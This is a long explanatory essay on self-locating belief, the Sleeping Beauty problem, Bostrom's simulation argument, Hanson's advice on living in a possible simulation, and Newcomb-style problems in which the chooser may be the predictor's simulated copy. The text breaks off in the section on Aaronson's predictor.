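# Might I Be the Copy? Simulated and Hypothetical Observers Who Care About the Real World

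## The question and the ideas it rests on

To learn what a person would do when facing a choice, somebody may run a simulated copy of that person, detailed enough to think the person's thoughts. If the copy cannot tell that it is a copy, the original person cannot rule out being the copy. Since about 2001, philosophers and decision theorists have asked how someone in that position should choose, and whether a copy has any reason to care about the world outside the simulation.

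In an invented case, a foundation will give Maria $50,000 if she is the kind of person who would leave a $100 note on a table when free to take it. Last week its engineers scanned her brain. Last night they ran a simulated copy of her in a small room with a $100 note on a table. The foundation paid the original Maria the $50,000 only if the copy left the note. Either way, the engineers then switched the copy off. This morning the original Maria sits in a room that looks just the same, with a real $100 note in front of her, and what she does with it has no effect on the grant. The original and the copy both know all of this. Maria therefore cannot tell from anything she sees or remembers whether it is last night or this morning.

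What Maria should do depends on how likely she is to be the copy, what her choice changes if she is, and how much the copy cares about that change. Here the copy's choice settles the grant, but the whole benefit goes to the original, who is a different person, however similar. Let *p* be the probability that Maria is the copy, and let *c*, the copy's care weight, be how much the copy values a gain to the original as a fraction of how much the original values it. If Maria counts only what her own choice brings about, leaving the note has an expected gain of *p* × *c* × $50,000 and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100. At even odds, leaving it is better if *c* exceeds 1/500. But if *c* is zero, because the copy doesn't care about the original, Maria has no reason to leave the note, whatever the value of *p*.

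### What kind of thing a copy is

Maria's doubt makes sense only if a copy could have her experiences. The usual reason for thinking it could is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. On this view, pain is the state that injury tends to produce and that makes a creature wince and protect the sore spot. That state could occur in silicon as well as in nerve cells. Functionalism about consciousness extends the claim to how things feel. If it is right, a program that reproduced the workings of Maria's brain closely enough would see a table and a note, remember her childhood, and wonder whether it was a program. Critics answer that a program may model a feeling without having one, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. If the critics are right, Maria can conclude that she is the original because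 she is conscious. Someone unsure who is right should lower *p* accordingly, but not to zero.

Suppose now that the foundation has no engineers, so it asks Maria's sister what Maria would do with the note. The sister thinks about it and answers correctly. Her answer is at most a decision copy of Maria, something whose choice matches Maria's whether or not it experiences anything. It is not a subjective duplicate, someone whose experiences and evidence Maria could not tell from her own. The Maria her sister imagined, who would have sat in that room had anyone put her there, is a hypothetical copy. Unlike a simulated copy, which exists on a computer and on the functionalist view has a life of a few minutes, a hypothetical copy belongs to a situation that did not occur and that nobody need have simulated. It is much less clear what it would mean to give some probability to being a hypothetical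 copy, or why its choices should matter to anyone. Still, some people seem to let such a person's prospects count, because they pay in the puzzle called counterfactual mugging, where a stranger asks for money by citing a prize that a coin toss has already ruled out.

### Not knowing which one is

Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a self-locating belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the idea with a case from David Lewis. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Maria likewise has a complete account of the foundation's procedure but cannot tell where she fits in it.

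Such beliefs fit badly with conditionalization, the usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, a proposition that has become certain stays certain. But a professor who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon has to give up that certainty half an hour later, without having made any mistake. Nobody disputes that something in the rule has to change, but it is less clear what should replace it. Adam Elga brought the best-known test case into philosophy.

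In the Sleeping Beauty problem (Elga 2000, *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*), researchers put a woman to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

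One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once however it landed, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. She keeps her credence (her degree of belief) of 1/2 in heads and divides the other half between the two tails wakings, 1/4 each. Halfing means keeping your prior odds between possible worlds and splitting each world's share among the places you might occupy in it.

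The rival answer is 1/3. Over a thousand repetitions there would be about 500 heads wakings and 1,000 tails wakings, so a third of all wakings follow heads. A halfer can accept this and reply that the coin lands heads in half of all *experiments*, so it remains open which count Beauty's credence should match. Elga therefore argued for 1/3 without relying on frequencies. Beauty might be in any of three predicaments: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, since the two wakings feel alike and the same facts about the world hold in both. So tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday must be equally probable. The researchers need the result of the toss only on Monday night, so it can make no difference whether they toss the coin before or after the Monday waking. Suppose they toss it after.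 If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would be 1/2, because a fair coin would still be waiting to be tossed. So heads-Monday and tails-Monday must also be equally probable. All three predicaments are then equally probable, so each has probability 1/3.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, given that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
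| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last column shows a drawback of halfing. A halfer who updates in the ordinary way on learning that it is Monday ends up with credence 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis, who defended 1/2 in 2001, accepted this result. Double halfers reject it. They hold that Beauty's credence should stay at 1/2 when she learns the day, so they give up ordinary updating for this sort of evidence.

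Thirding has its own problem. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, yet she is already certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday, although she expects to learn nothing new about the world and to remain rational. Elga accepted this odd result and explained it by Beauty's uncertainty about what day it is when she wakes. Her credence in heads is then a weighted average of 1/2 (her credence if it is Monday, which has probability 2/3) and 0 (her credence if it is Tuesday, which has probability 1/3), which is 1/3. On Sunday she knows what day it is, so she has no such average to take. Most published authors favor 1/3, but a persistent minority disagrees.

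If a copy replaces the Tuesday waking, the problem is nearly Maria's. A coin now decides whether anyone runs a copy: on heads there is only the original, and on tails there is the original and one copy. Halfing makes the probability of being the copy 1/4, and thirding makes it 1/3. The gap widens as the number of copies grows. If tails brings *n* copies, halfing gives 1/2 × *n*/(*n* + 1), which never reaches 1/2, while thirding gives *n*/(*n* + 2), which is 99.8 percent for a thousand copies. The two rules disagree only when the number of copies is uncertain. In the original story, the foundation ran exactly one copy with no coin involved, so both rules put Maria's chance of being the copy at 1/2.

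### Sampling oneself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its general principles. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) defended a preliminary form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which he later refined. Under SSA, observers reason as if they were drawn at random from their reference class, the set of observers among whom they count themselves. Bostrom rejected the self-indication assumption (SIA), which lets observers treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. In later usage, as in the LessWrong entry *self indication assumption*, "SIA" usually covers both ideas. Observers then reason as if they were drawn at random from all *possible* observers, each weighted by the probability that it exists.

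Bostrom's Incubator case illustrates both assumptions. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one man, who has a black beard, or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. They wake in dark rooms and know the set-up. Each man's credence that he is the only one is 1/2 with SSA alone and 1/3 with SIA added. Then the lights come on and a man sees that his beard is black. He was certain to see this if he is the only man and had a 1/2 chance of seeing it if there are two, so by Bayes' theorem his credence that he is the only one rises to 2/3 with SSA alone and to 1/2 with SIA added. These figures match those in the Sleeping Beauty table, where learning that it is Monday corresponds to seeing a black beard.

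The statistician Radford Neal gave a simple reason for the match in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). For any hypothesis about the world, let C be the number of observers it puts in the reference class and D the number who have exactly one's own evidence. SSA alone multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by D/C. Adding SIA multiplies it by C as well. The C's cancel, leaving the prior times D. This is the thirder's rule, under which a hypothesis gains in proportion to the number of people in it whom one might be. SSA alone gives the halfer's answer if the reference class contains only people with one's own evidence, because D/C is then 1 for every hypothesis that includes such people, and the prior odds among those hypotheses don't change.

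With a wider reference class, SSA alone gives other answers. Bostrom analyzed Sleeping Beauty in terms of observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience. Suppose Beauty counts all her own observer-moments during the experiment, including those when she knows what day it is. She then has her present evidence in one of three observer-moments if the coin lands heads and in two of four if it lands tails, so her credence in heads is 2/5. If she also counts a great many outsiders, it approaches 1/3. Bostrom thought this reconciled the two camps, since each answer is right for some choice of class. Neal concluded that SSA should be dropped, because which observers one chooses to count has no connection with what the world is like and so should not influence one's beliefs about it. Neal's position seems stronger, at least when a copy wants to know the odds of being a copy.

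SIA avoids the problem of reference classes but has a different one, which Bostrom called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose two theories of the cosmos fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA favours the second theory by a trillion to one, and continues to favour it despite almost any experimental evidence against it. Neal's own method assumes neither SSA nor SIA. One conditions only on the fact that *somebody* has all of one's memories. Where it is clear how to apply SSA and SIA together, this method gives the same results as they do, including 1/3 for Beauty.

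### Newcomb's problem

Even if Maria knows the odds that she is a copy, she needs a rule for choosing how to act on them. The two leading rules lead to different choices when somebody has predicted what the chooser will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the chooser to take both.

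| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), one chooses the act whose effects are best. Here that means taking both boxes, because the contents are already in place and the choice cannot alter them. For any probability *m* that the chooser gives to the million being there, taking one box is worth *m* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out, which here means taking the opaque box alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the EDT values for a predictor whom the chooser trusts to be right 95 percent of the time. One box is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000,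 and two boxes are worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 plus 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000. With these payoffs, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05 percent of the time for one box to be the better choice under EDT.

People who take one box point out that they are the ones who end up rich. The causal theorist replies, in the same textbook, that passengers in business class are richer than those in economy, yet nobody concludes that flying business class makes people rich. Those who took one box and got a million would have got the million whatever they chose, and they gave up another $1,000 by not taking both. A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the chooser to do well would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque box was empty or full. The chooser knows this without having to ask, and it is hard to see how ignoring that advice could be rational.

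EDT also has trouble with more everyday cases. Suppose a smoker believes, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does no harm and that a single gene causes both the urge to smoke and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene. On Schwarz's figures, the chance of cancer is 80 percent for those who smoke and 20 percent for those who do not, and cancer is ten times as bad as smoking is pleasant. The expected utility is therefore −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. Under EDT, the smoker should give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a disease that abstaining does nothing to prevent. Causal theorists regard this as a refutation, but philosophers still disagree. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 percent took both boxes and 31.2 percent took one.

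### A policy beforehand and an act now

Part of the disagreement is about when to ask the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial reconciliation between the two sides. A rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will lead the predictor to fill the box. But taking only one box is still irrational when the time comes to choose, because the disposition has already influenced the predictor and taking both boxes adds $1,000. A causal theorist can therefore approve of cultivating the disposition but not of acting on it, since these are separate choices.

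Decision theorists call the earlier standpoint *ex ante*, Latin for "beforehand". The ex ante optimal policy is the way of acting that one would have chosen to commit to before learning which situation one is in, and in Newcomb's problem that policy is to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor worked from the chooser's DNA at birth, no commitment the chooser makes later in life affects the box, so a causal theorist who plans ahead will still plan to take both. They therefore evaluate policies evidentially, by how well a person can expect to do given that he or she follows the policy, whether or not adopting it causes that result.

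Maria's case has the same structure. Before the scan, she would gladly have committed to leaving the note, giving up $100 for a $50,000 grant. In the room, if she were sure it was morning, taking the note would make her $100 richer and change nothing else. But while a policy covers both the night and the morning, each act takes place in only one of them, and she does not know which one she is in. Because of this, a causal decision theorist in her position may have a reason to leave the note. Several writers later applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the chooser might be a simulation inside the predictor.

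## 2001: Robin Hanson on how to live if one may be simulated

Maria knows that engineers ran a copy of her. Most people have no such information about themselves, but in early 2001 Nick Bostrom circulated a draft arguing that they might still be in a simulation. The economist Robin Hanson read it and within weeks wrote a short essay on how to live if you take that possibility seriously.

### Bostrom's argument

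The published version of *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2003) assumes that simulated people could be conscious and estimates how much computation simulating them would take. Simulating the whole mental history of humankind, which Bostrom calls an ancestor-simulation, would require roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only mechanisms that engineers already understand, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run one in about a millionth of a second. A civilization with many such computers could run an enormous number of ancestor-simulations using only a small fraction of its resources.

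Let *s* be the share of human-level civilizations that survive long enough to have this computing power, *w* the share of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each willing civilization runs. For every original history there are then *s* × *w* × *N* simulated ones on average. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is therefore

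*f* = (*s* × *w* × *N*) / (*s* × *w* × *N* + 1)

where the 1 stands for the original history. Suppose that one civilization in a hundred survives, that one survivor in a hundred is willing, and that each willing one runs a million simulations. There are then 100 simulated histories for each original, and *f* is 100/101, or 99 percent. If each runs only a thousand, *f* falls to 9 percent.

Bostrom expects *N* to be so large that *f* can be well below one only if *s* or *w* is very close to zero. At least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilization survives that long, almost no surviving civilization wants to run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation. He does not claim to know which, and suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom later put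 the chance that we are in a simulation at about 20 percent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers put it at about 25 percent.

### From the fraction to one's own chance

The fraction *f* describes a population. To get from it to a credence about oneself, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle: if a fraction *x* of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing one knows bears on whether one's own experiences are simulated, one's credence in being simulated should be *x*. He compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that *x* percent of people carry and that has no visible effect. Anyone who has not been tested should have *x* percent credence in carrying it, even though everyone's life is different. He adds that if nearly everyone is in a simulation and everyone bets on being in one, nearly everyone wins.

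The betting argument is weaker than it looks. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) notes that it adds up winnings over the whole population, and asks why a bettor should want to maximize that total. Her example is the Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of random matter and usually lasts only a moment. Even if vast numbers of these had one's present experiences, a person might reasonably not care whether they won their bets, since they would vanish before they could enjoy the money. That person would bet as if the chance of being one were zero. Adlam concludes that betting odds among exact duplicates express whose winnings one cares about, and that Bostrom's argument can establish at most that *if* you care equally about all your duplicates, you should give a high credence to being in a simulation. Her objection has less force against the DNA comparison, where everybody's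 experiences differ.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument weakens the evidence for *f*. To conclude that we are probably in a simulation, one has to believe that simulated people greatly outnumber real ones. That is partly a claim about how many people there are at the ground level of reality, and people in a simulation would have little evidence about that, as Thomas (2021) observes in *Simulation Expectation*. Their knowledge of computers and human ambitions comes from the simulated world. So as someone becomes more confident that they are simulated, they have less reason to trust the premise that led them to that conclusion.

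Thomas repairs the argument by first supposing that one is not in a simulation. Evidence about computing power is then good evidence about what one's own descendants could do. If, on this assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that they will simulate nobody like us and a 10 percent chance that they will simulate a hundred such people for every real one, the expected ratio of simulated to real people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100, or 10. Thomas proves that the odds of being in a simulation must be at least as high as this expected ratio. In the example, being real in a world without simulations gets nine units of probability, and being real in a world with them gets one. Simulated people are a hundred times as numerous as real people in the second world, so being simulated gets 100 units. The odds of being simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, even though the initial assumption gave only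 a 10 percent chance that anyone would run the simulations.

This conclusion seems too strong for its premises, because whether it follows depends on the dispute between halfers and thirders. Suppose the 10 percent is one's credence in the crowded world *before* supposing that one is real. For a thirder this makes no difference, just as a thirder's credence in heads returns to 1/2 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. A halfer will treat being real as strong evidence against the crowded world, where real people are rare, and will cut its probability from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. The expected ratio is then 0.11, and the odds are about 9 to 1 in favour of being real. Thomas's theorem still holds, but the halfer applies it to a much lower expected ratio.

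Thomas discusses another reason to doubt that one is simulated. Astronomers have found that the universe is more than ten billion years old and was lifeless almost everywhere for most of that time. Few simulations would contain such a universe, since it would take much less computation to simulate one inhabited patch and make the rest *look* old and empty. Someone who counts the age of the universe as evidence therefore has strong reason to think they are real. Thomas tentatively answers that our evidence may be only that the universe appears old and mostly lifeless, as it would in a simulation too. Philosophers have no agreed way to settle which of these is our evidence. A credence of 10 or 20 percent in being in a simulation is defensible, and so is a much smaller one.

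### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argued that the possibility of being in a simulation can matter in practice even without specific clues, such as a visible flaw in the scenery. Many people had assumed it could not. Hanson left the size of the probability open, but held that a decision should rest on a weighted average over the different worlds one might be in. If an act would have different consequences in a simulated world, and one cares about them, any probability above zero should influence the choice somewhat, and a higher probability should influence it more.

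By "should", Hanson meant only what serves the usual human preferences: to live longer and avoid pain, for oneself and for others, and to be well thought of and have influence. He guessed what simulations are like from the ones people already make. He expected our descendants to run some simulations for research but most for entertainment, like a game in which the player is a film star at a party at the turn of the millennium.

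Simulating detail takes a lot of computation, so such a simulation would probably be limited in time and space. The party might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few visible from its windows. If the player walked out into the city, the program might erase the guests to make room for people in the street. A guest who knew this and wanted to live would try to keep the player happy and indoors. The guest would also have little reason to save for a retirement that would never come, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, since the simulation would not include them.

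Nobody knows exactly when a simulation would end, but if most of the simulations one might be in end early, the expected value of saving for later still falls. Suppose you give a 20 percent chance to being in a simulation and a 10 percent chance that such a simulation lasts until you retire. Leaving ordinary risks aside, the chance that your retirement will happen is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Money you save must then buy about 22 percent more enjoyment in retirement than it would buy today, because 1/0.82 is about 1.22. Over thirty years, that raises the return you should demand by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. If the chance of being in a simulation is only 2 percent, your savings need to buy less than 2 percent more enjoyment. Hanson's advice to "live more for today" is therefore quite mild unless the probability of being in a simulation is high.

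The same calculation applies to distant people. Hanson thought a program might generate behaviour from statistics or replay stored records for people far from the main characters, and that some faces in a crowd might be simple routines that only wiggle and mumble. Helping them does no good if no one is there to feel anything. If distant strangers have a 10 percent chance of being simulated in full, the expected benefit of helping them falls by the same 18 percent. The benefit of helping people in the same room falls less, because a simulation that includes you in detail is likely to include them in detail too.

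Hanson drew several similar conclusions. If the people running a simulation stop it when they get bored, it makes sense to be entertaining, to stay close to important events and to keep famous people interested, since a visitor from the future may be playing one of them. If they like to punish and reward, it makes sense to live in a way they would praise. It may even help if about as many people say they are in a simulation as said so in real history.

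Hanson's advice depends on guesses about other people's motives, as the programmer Hal Finney complained when Hanson first posted the essay to a mailing list. In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), Hanson replied that the same is true of most thinking about the future, and that one should rely on the guesses one is most confident of. He also conceded Finney's point that if our descendants are simulating us, humanity lasted long enough to have them, which is a reason to be more hopeful about the future. But that hope is about real history, and it doesn't help a simulated party guest whose simulation ends at dawn.

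A stronger objection to treating the party as typical is that most simulations could be small while most simulated people were in large ones, and what matters to you is where most of the people are. A simulation of all human history contains about 100 billion people, so, as Bostrom notes, single-mind simulations would have to outnumber complete ones by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people were in them. By the same count, a party of fifty would have to run two billion times for each full history. On the other hand, small simulations take little computing. If simulating brains takes most of the computing, as Bostrom thinks, then a given amount of computing produces about the same amount of experience whether it is used for one long history or a great many parties. So the answer depends on how the people in charge divide their computing time, and Hanson's guess that they would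 use much of it for entertainment is reasonable but still a guess. Bostrom himself thought the practical consequences were slight. He argued that the best guide to how the creators of a simulation have arranged it is the ordinary study of the world we see.

### People who care only about the real world

Hanson also considered the case in which every simulation is a faithful copy of all human history, including the indefinite future. Then nothing ends early, the people in Ethiopia are as fully simulated as anyone else, and there is no reason to save less or give less. The only people with any reason to change their plans would be those who want to influence *real* history or who want *real* people to think well of them. Hanson wrote that such influence is harder to have than it seems, because a person in a simulation can affect the real world only by affecting whoever is watching.

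This sounds like bad news for anyone who wants to change history, but it need not alter what that person does. Let *p* be the probability of being in a simulation. Suppose you are choosing between two acts and care only about the real world. Let *R* be how much better the first act is for the real world if you are real, and let *S* be how much better it is for the real world if you are in a simulation. The expected advantage of the first act is

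(1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × *S*

If nothing you do inside a simulation can reach the real world, then *S* is zero and only the first term is left. Changing *p* scales that term without changing its sign, so whichever act is better if you are real is better overall, as long as *p* is less than one. Suppose *p* is 99.9 percent and you can choose between a career that would save 1,000 real lives if you are real and one that would save ten. The expected numbers of lives saved are 1 and 0.01, so the first career is still a hundred times better. Someone who cares only about the real world, and could not affect it from inside a simulation, should therefore decide as if they were real.

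Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes a version of this reply from the American futurist Michael Vassar. Vassar says that if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a great deal if you are right.

The reply is correct only if *everything* at stake is in the real world, which is true for very few people. Suppose an afternoon of campaigning would do the real world 50 units of good if you are real, and would reduce your comfort by one unit either way. At a 20 percent chance of being in a simulation, the expected good is 40 units and you should go. At 99 percent, it is half a unit and you should stay at home. Even a slight concern for your own comfort is enough to make the decision depend on *p*.

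It also depends on not caring about simulated people, and an altruist may well care about them. Imagine one real Earth and 999 simulated ones that will all stop within a century. One project would do 10,000 units of good in the far future, which only the real Earth has. Another would do 20 units of good for people alive now, on whichever Earth you are. You have a one in a thousand chance of being on the real Earth, so the first project has an expected value of 10 units. If only real people count, the second has an expected value of 0.02 units, so the first is far better. If simulated people count equally, the second has an expected value of 20 units and is twice as good as the first.

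Tomasik reaches the same conclusion by treating you as all your copies at once. Your decision copies on the other Earths make the same choice you do, so in the example you choose between one gain of 10,000 units and a thousand gains of 20. The totals are larger, but the second project is still twice as good as the first. Tomasik shows that in his model the two ways of reasoning always give the same ratio. Hanson later took a different route with his "leverage penalty", a discount on the probability of being one of the few people able to affect very many others.

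The last assumption is that *S* is zero, and Hanson's remark about the watchers bears on it. If someone is running the simulation to learn something, what people do inside it may change what happens outside. Tomasik doubts that this gives us much reason to do anything in particular. He argues that anyone able to run such a simulation would have better ways to do science than watching simulated primates, and that one run among a great many adds about as much information as one reply to a survey of 5,000 people. We also don't know which acts would be useful to the simulators or whether we would approve of their aims. For simulations of history in general, his doubts seem right.

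But they do not apply to Maria, whose copy's choice settles the grant. If she cares only about what happens to the original, *S* is the whole $50,000, which at even odds easily outweighs the $100 note. Deciding as if real would mean taking the note, a serious mistake. The reply therefore fails when somebody is running the simulation to learn about the very choice one is making. Whether a copy would care about the original is a separate question. It also arises in Neal's *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), where the chooser may be a predictor's simulation and may be indifferent to the real person.

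Hanson's advice about retirement survives all this, because it concerns what happens to you, whichever person you are. A toothache in a simulation hurts as much as a real one, at least if functionalism is true, and your life ends when the simulation stops. So if you care about yourself, it matters even in a simulation whether you spend your money now or save it for a retirement that never comes, and this possibility should get more weight as *p* grows. For the same reason, the advice to care less about distant strangers is sound only if they are probably crude stand-ins that can't suffer.

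### Whether anyone would simulate this era

Hanson later doubted that our descendants would take enough interest in us. In August 2020 he asked people on Twitter to choose among Bostrom's three options and a fourth, that Bostrom was wrong and other options existed. He reported in *Sim Argument Confidence* that 40 percent chose the fourth and the rest split about equally among the other three. The results were different when he asked instead for the chance of each option.

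| Option | Median chance in Hanson's fitted curves |
|---|---|
| We are living in a simulation | 0.11% |
| People in the future will not be able to make many simulated people | 347% |
| They will be able to, but will mostly choose not to simulate us | 16% |
| The argument is wrong | 27% |

The impossible chance of 347 percent appears because Hanson fitted a kind of curve that ignores the upper limit of 100 percent. It can only mean that many respondents gave this option a very high chance. The poll measured opinion among people who answer Hanson's questions and is not evidence about the future. It does suggest that people are much more confident that they are not in a simulation than that Bostrom's argument is flawed.

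Hanson himself chose the third row. People today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers. Our descendants may become very different from us and prefer stories about creatures like themselves. If they live close to subsistence, and a conscious simulated person takes nearly as many resources to support as one of them, they will not make many for fun. Interest in the past also seems to fade faster than population shrinks as one looks back. In the farming era, population roughly halved with each millennium back, but Hanson judges that people are far less than half as interested in the year 500 as in 1500. A reader replied with Google search figures that show a less regular pattern. Ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece each draw about as much interest as the First World War, and the Middle Ages draw about three times as much.

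In *Fading Past Blocks Simulation Argument*, Hanson turned the idea into a model. Population grows exponentially forever. At every time, a fixed share *a* of everyone alive is a simulated ancestor. The share of those simulations that portray any given era falls as time passes, and it falls *b* times as fast as population grows. If *b* is greater than 1, the number of simulated people from our time keeps shrinking as the future goes on, even though the total population keeps rising. Added up over the whole future, the number of simulated people for each real person of our time is

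*F* = *a* × *b* / (*b* − 1)

and the chance of being one of them is *F*/(*F* + 1). In Hanson's first example, a tenth of all people are simulated ancestors, and interest in the past falls by 12 percent whenever population rises by 10 percent, so *b* is 1.2. Then *F* is 0.6 and the chance is 3/8. If only one person in a thousand is a simulated ancestor, it is about 0.6 percent. A delay before the first simulations lowers the result further. If population grows a thousandfold before they begin, the 3/8 becomes about 13 percent.

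One reader objected that Hanson had compared people at a single moment instead of comparing the real people of our time with all the simulations of them that anyone will ever run. Hanson correctly replied that his sum already covers the entire future, since the factor *b*/(*b* − 1) comes from adding up all later times. The model's real weakness is that *b* has to stay above 1 forever. If interest fades only as fast as population grows, or more slowly, the sum has no limit and Bostrom's conclusion returns. The same happens if interest stops falling at some very low level. Suppose that one in a thousand people is always a simulated ancestor, and that one in a billion of those always portrays this century. Simulated people of this century would then match the real ones in number once the future had contained a trillion times as much human experience as the century itself. Bostrom's argument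 is about futures of that size. Nobody can measure now how fast interest in us will fade over such a time, so the model gives a reason for doubt but can't settle the matter.

Harris gives a different reason to expect few simulations. A civilization that runs simulated people must expect some of them to run simulations of their own, and so on, until the computers running them all can't cope or their owners shut everything down. Since no civilization can be sure that it isn't simulated itself, each has a selfish reason not to start. This reason would have to stop nearly all of them. If one civilization in a hundred survives and each willing survivor runs a million simulations, only one survivor in a million could be willing if *f* is to be as low as 1 percent.

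These doubts all apply to simulations that people run because they are interested in the past. Someone who wants to predict what a particular person will do has a reason to simulate that person today, even if later generations might find the era dull.

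## 2001 to 2006: The chooser who may be inside the predictor

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has such a reason. The causal theorist's case for taking both boxes relies on the chooser knowing that the predictor has already moved. In the same year as Hanson's essay, Bostrom published a two-page puzzle about a chooser who doesn't know whether the predictor has moved.

### A choice that may come before the prediction

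Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) kept the boxes and the payoffs but made the timing uncertain. The predictor may have already moved, as in the standard story, or it may be waiting to see what the chooser does, and will then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the chooser takes that box alone. It moves first about half the time. If the chooser knew no more than this, CDT would recommend taking one box. If the predictor is still waiting, taking one box brings $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If it has already moved, taking one box costs $1,000. At even odds, taking one box is better by $499,000 on average.

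Bostrom then added a metapredictor, which has an excellent record of predicting both the predictor and the chooser. It tells the chooser that either the chooser will take both boxes and the predictor will move afterwards, or the chooser will take one box and the predictor has already moved.

Followers of EDT take one box and leave with a million dollars. For a causal theorist, leaning towards either choice is evidence that the other would be better. A causal theorist who leans towards taking both boxes has to conclude that the predictor is still waiting, so the choice will determine what goes into the opaque box and it is better to take one. But a causal theorist who leans towards one box has to conclude that the predictor has already moved, so taking both would add $1,000.

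Bostrom left this circle in the causal theorist's reasoning unresolved, but the payoffs suggest where it might stop. Let *r* be the chooser's credence that he or she will end up taking both boxes. Given what the metapredictor said, *r* is also the credence that the predictor is still waiting. Taking one box is then better by an expected *r* × $999,000 − (1 − *r*) × $1,000, which is zero when *r* is 1/1000. A chooser who is 99.9 percent sure of taking one box therefore has no reason to favor either option. It is doubtful whether this counts as a decision, since the chooser still has to take either one box or both. Causal theorists know this problem from an older puzzle, which Armendt discusses in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man wants to avoid Death, who has an appointment with him in either Damascus or Aleppo. If he thinks Damascus is more likely, he should go to Aleppo,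 but deciding to go there is strong evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo.

Under CDT, then, the right choice depends on whether the chooser expects to act before or after the box is filled. A few years later, two writers argued that the chooser cannot be sure which is the case in the standard problem either.

### Why an accurate predictor might need a copy

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how a predictor could play hundreds of times and never be wrong. He imagined a chooser who stands at the boxes and starts thinking about a childhood summer camp, an irritating counsellor and some hidden candy bars. The chooser counts the letters in the three names, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this choice, the predictor would have to know which memories would surface and how the chooser would use them.

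Since any memory could settle the choice in this way, Aaronson argued that predicting it is as hard as predicting anything else about the person. He called the task "you-complete", after the complete problems of computer science, any one of which can be used to solve every other problem in its class. A predictor that succeeds must be running a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the chooser. The chooser therefore can't tell whether he or she is the original or the copy, even by pinching himself or herself, because the copy does the same.

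Part of Aaronson's conclusion follows from his definition. He counted as "you" anything that suffices to predict your behaviour, which makes any accurate predictor a copy but leaves open whether it has experiences. His readers also doubted that accurate prediction requires so much detail. One pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which box the person will pick, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the person *could* base the choice on anything, so the predictor has to be ready for anything. But he also narrowed his claim, saying that the copy need exist only at the moment of choice, while the person is thinking about something relevant to the boxes.

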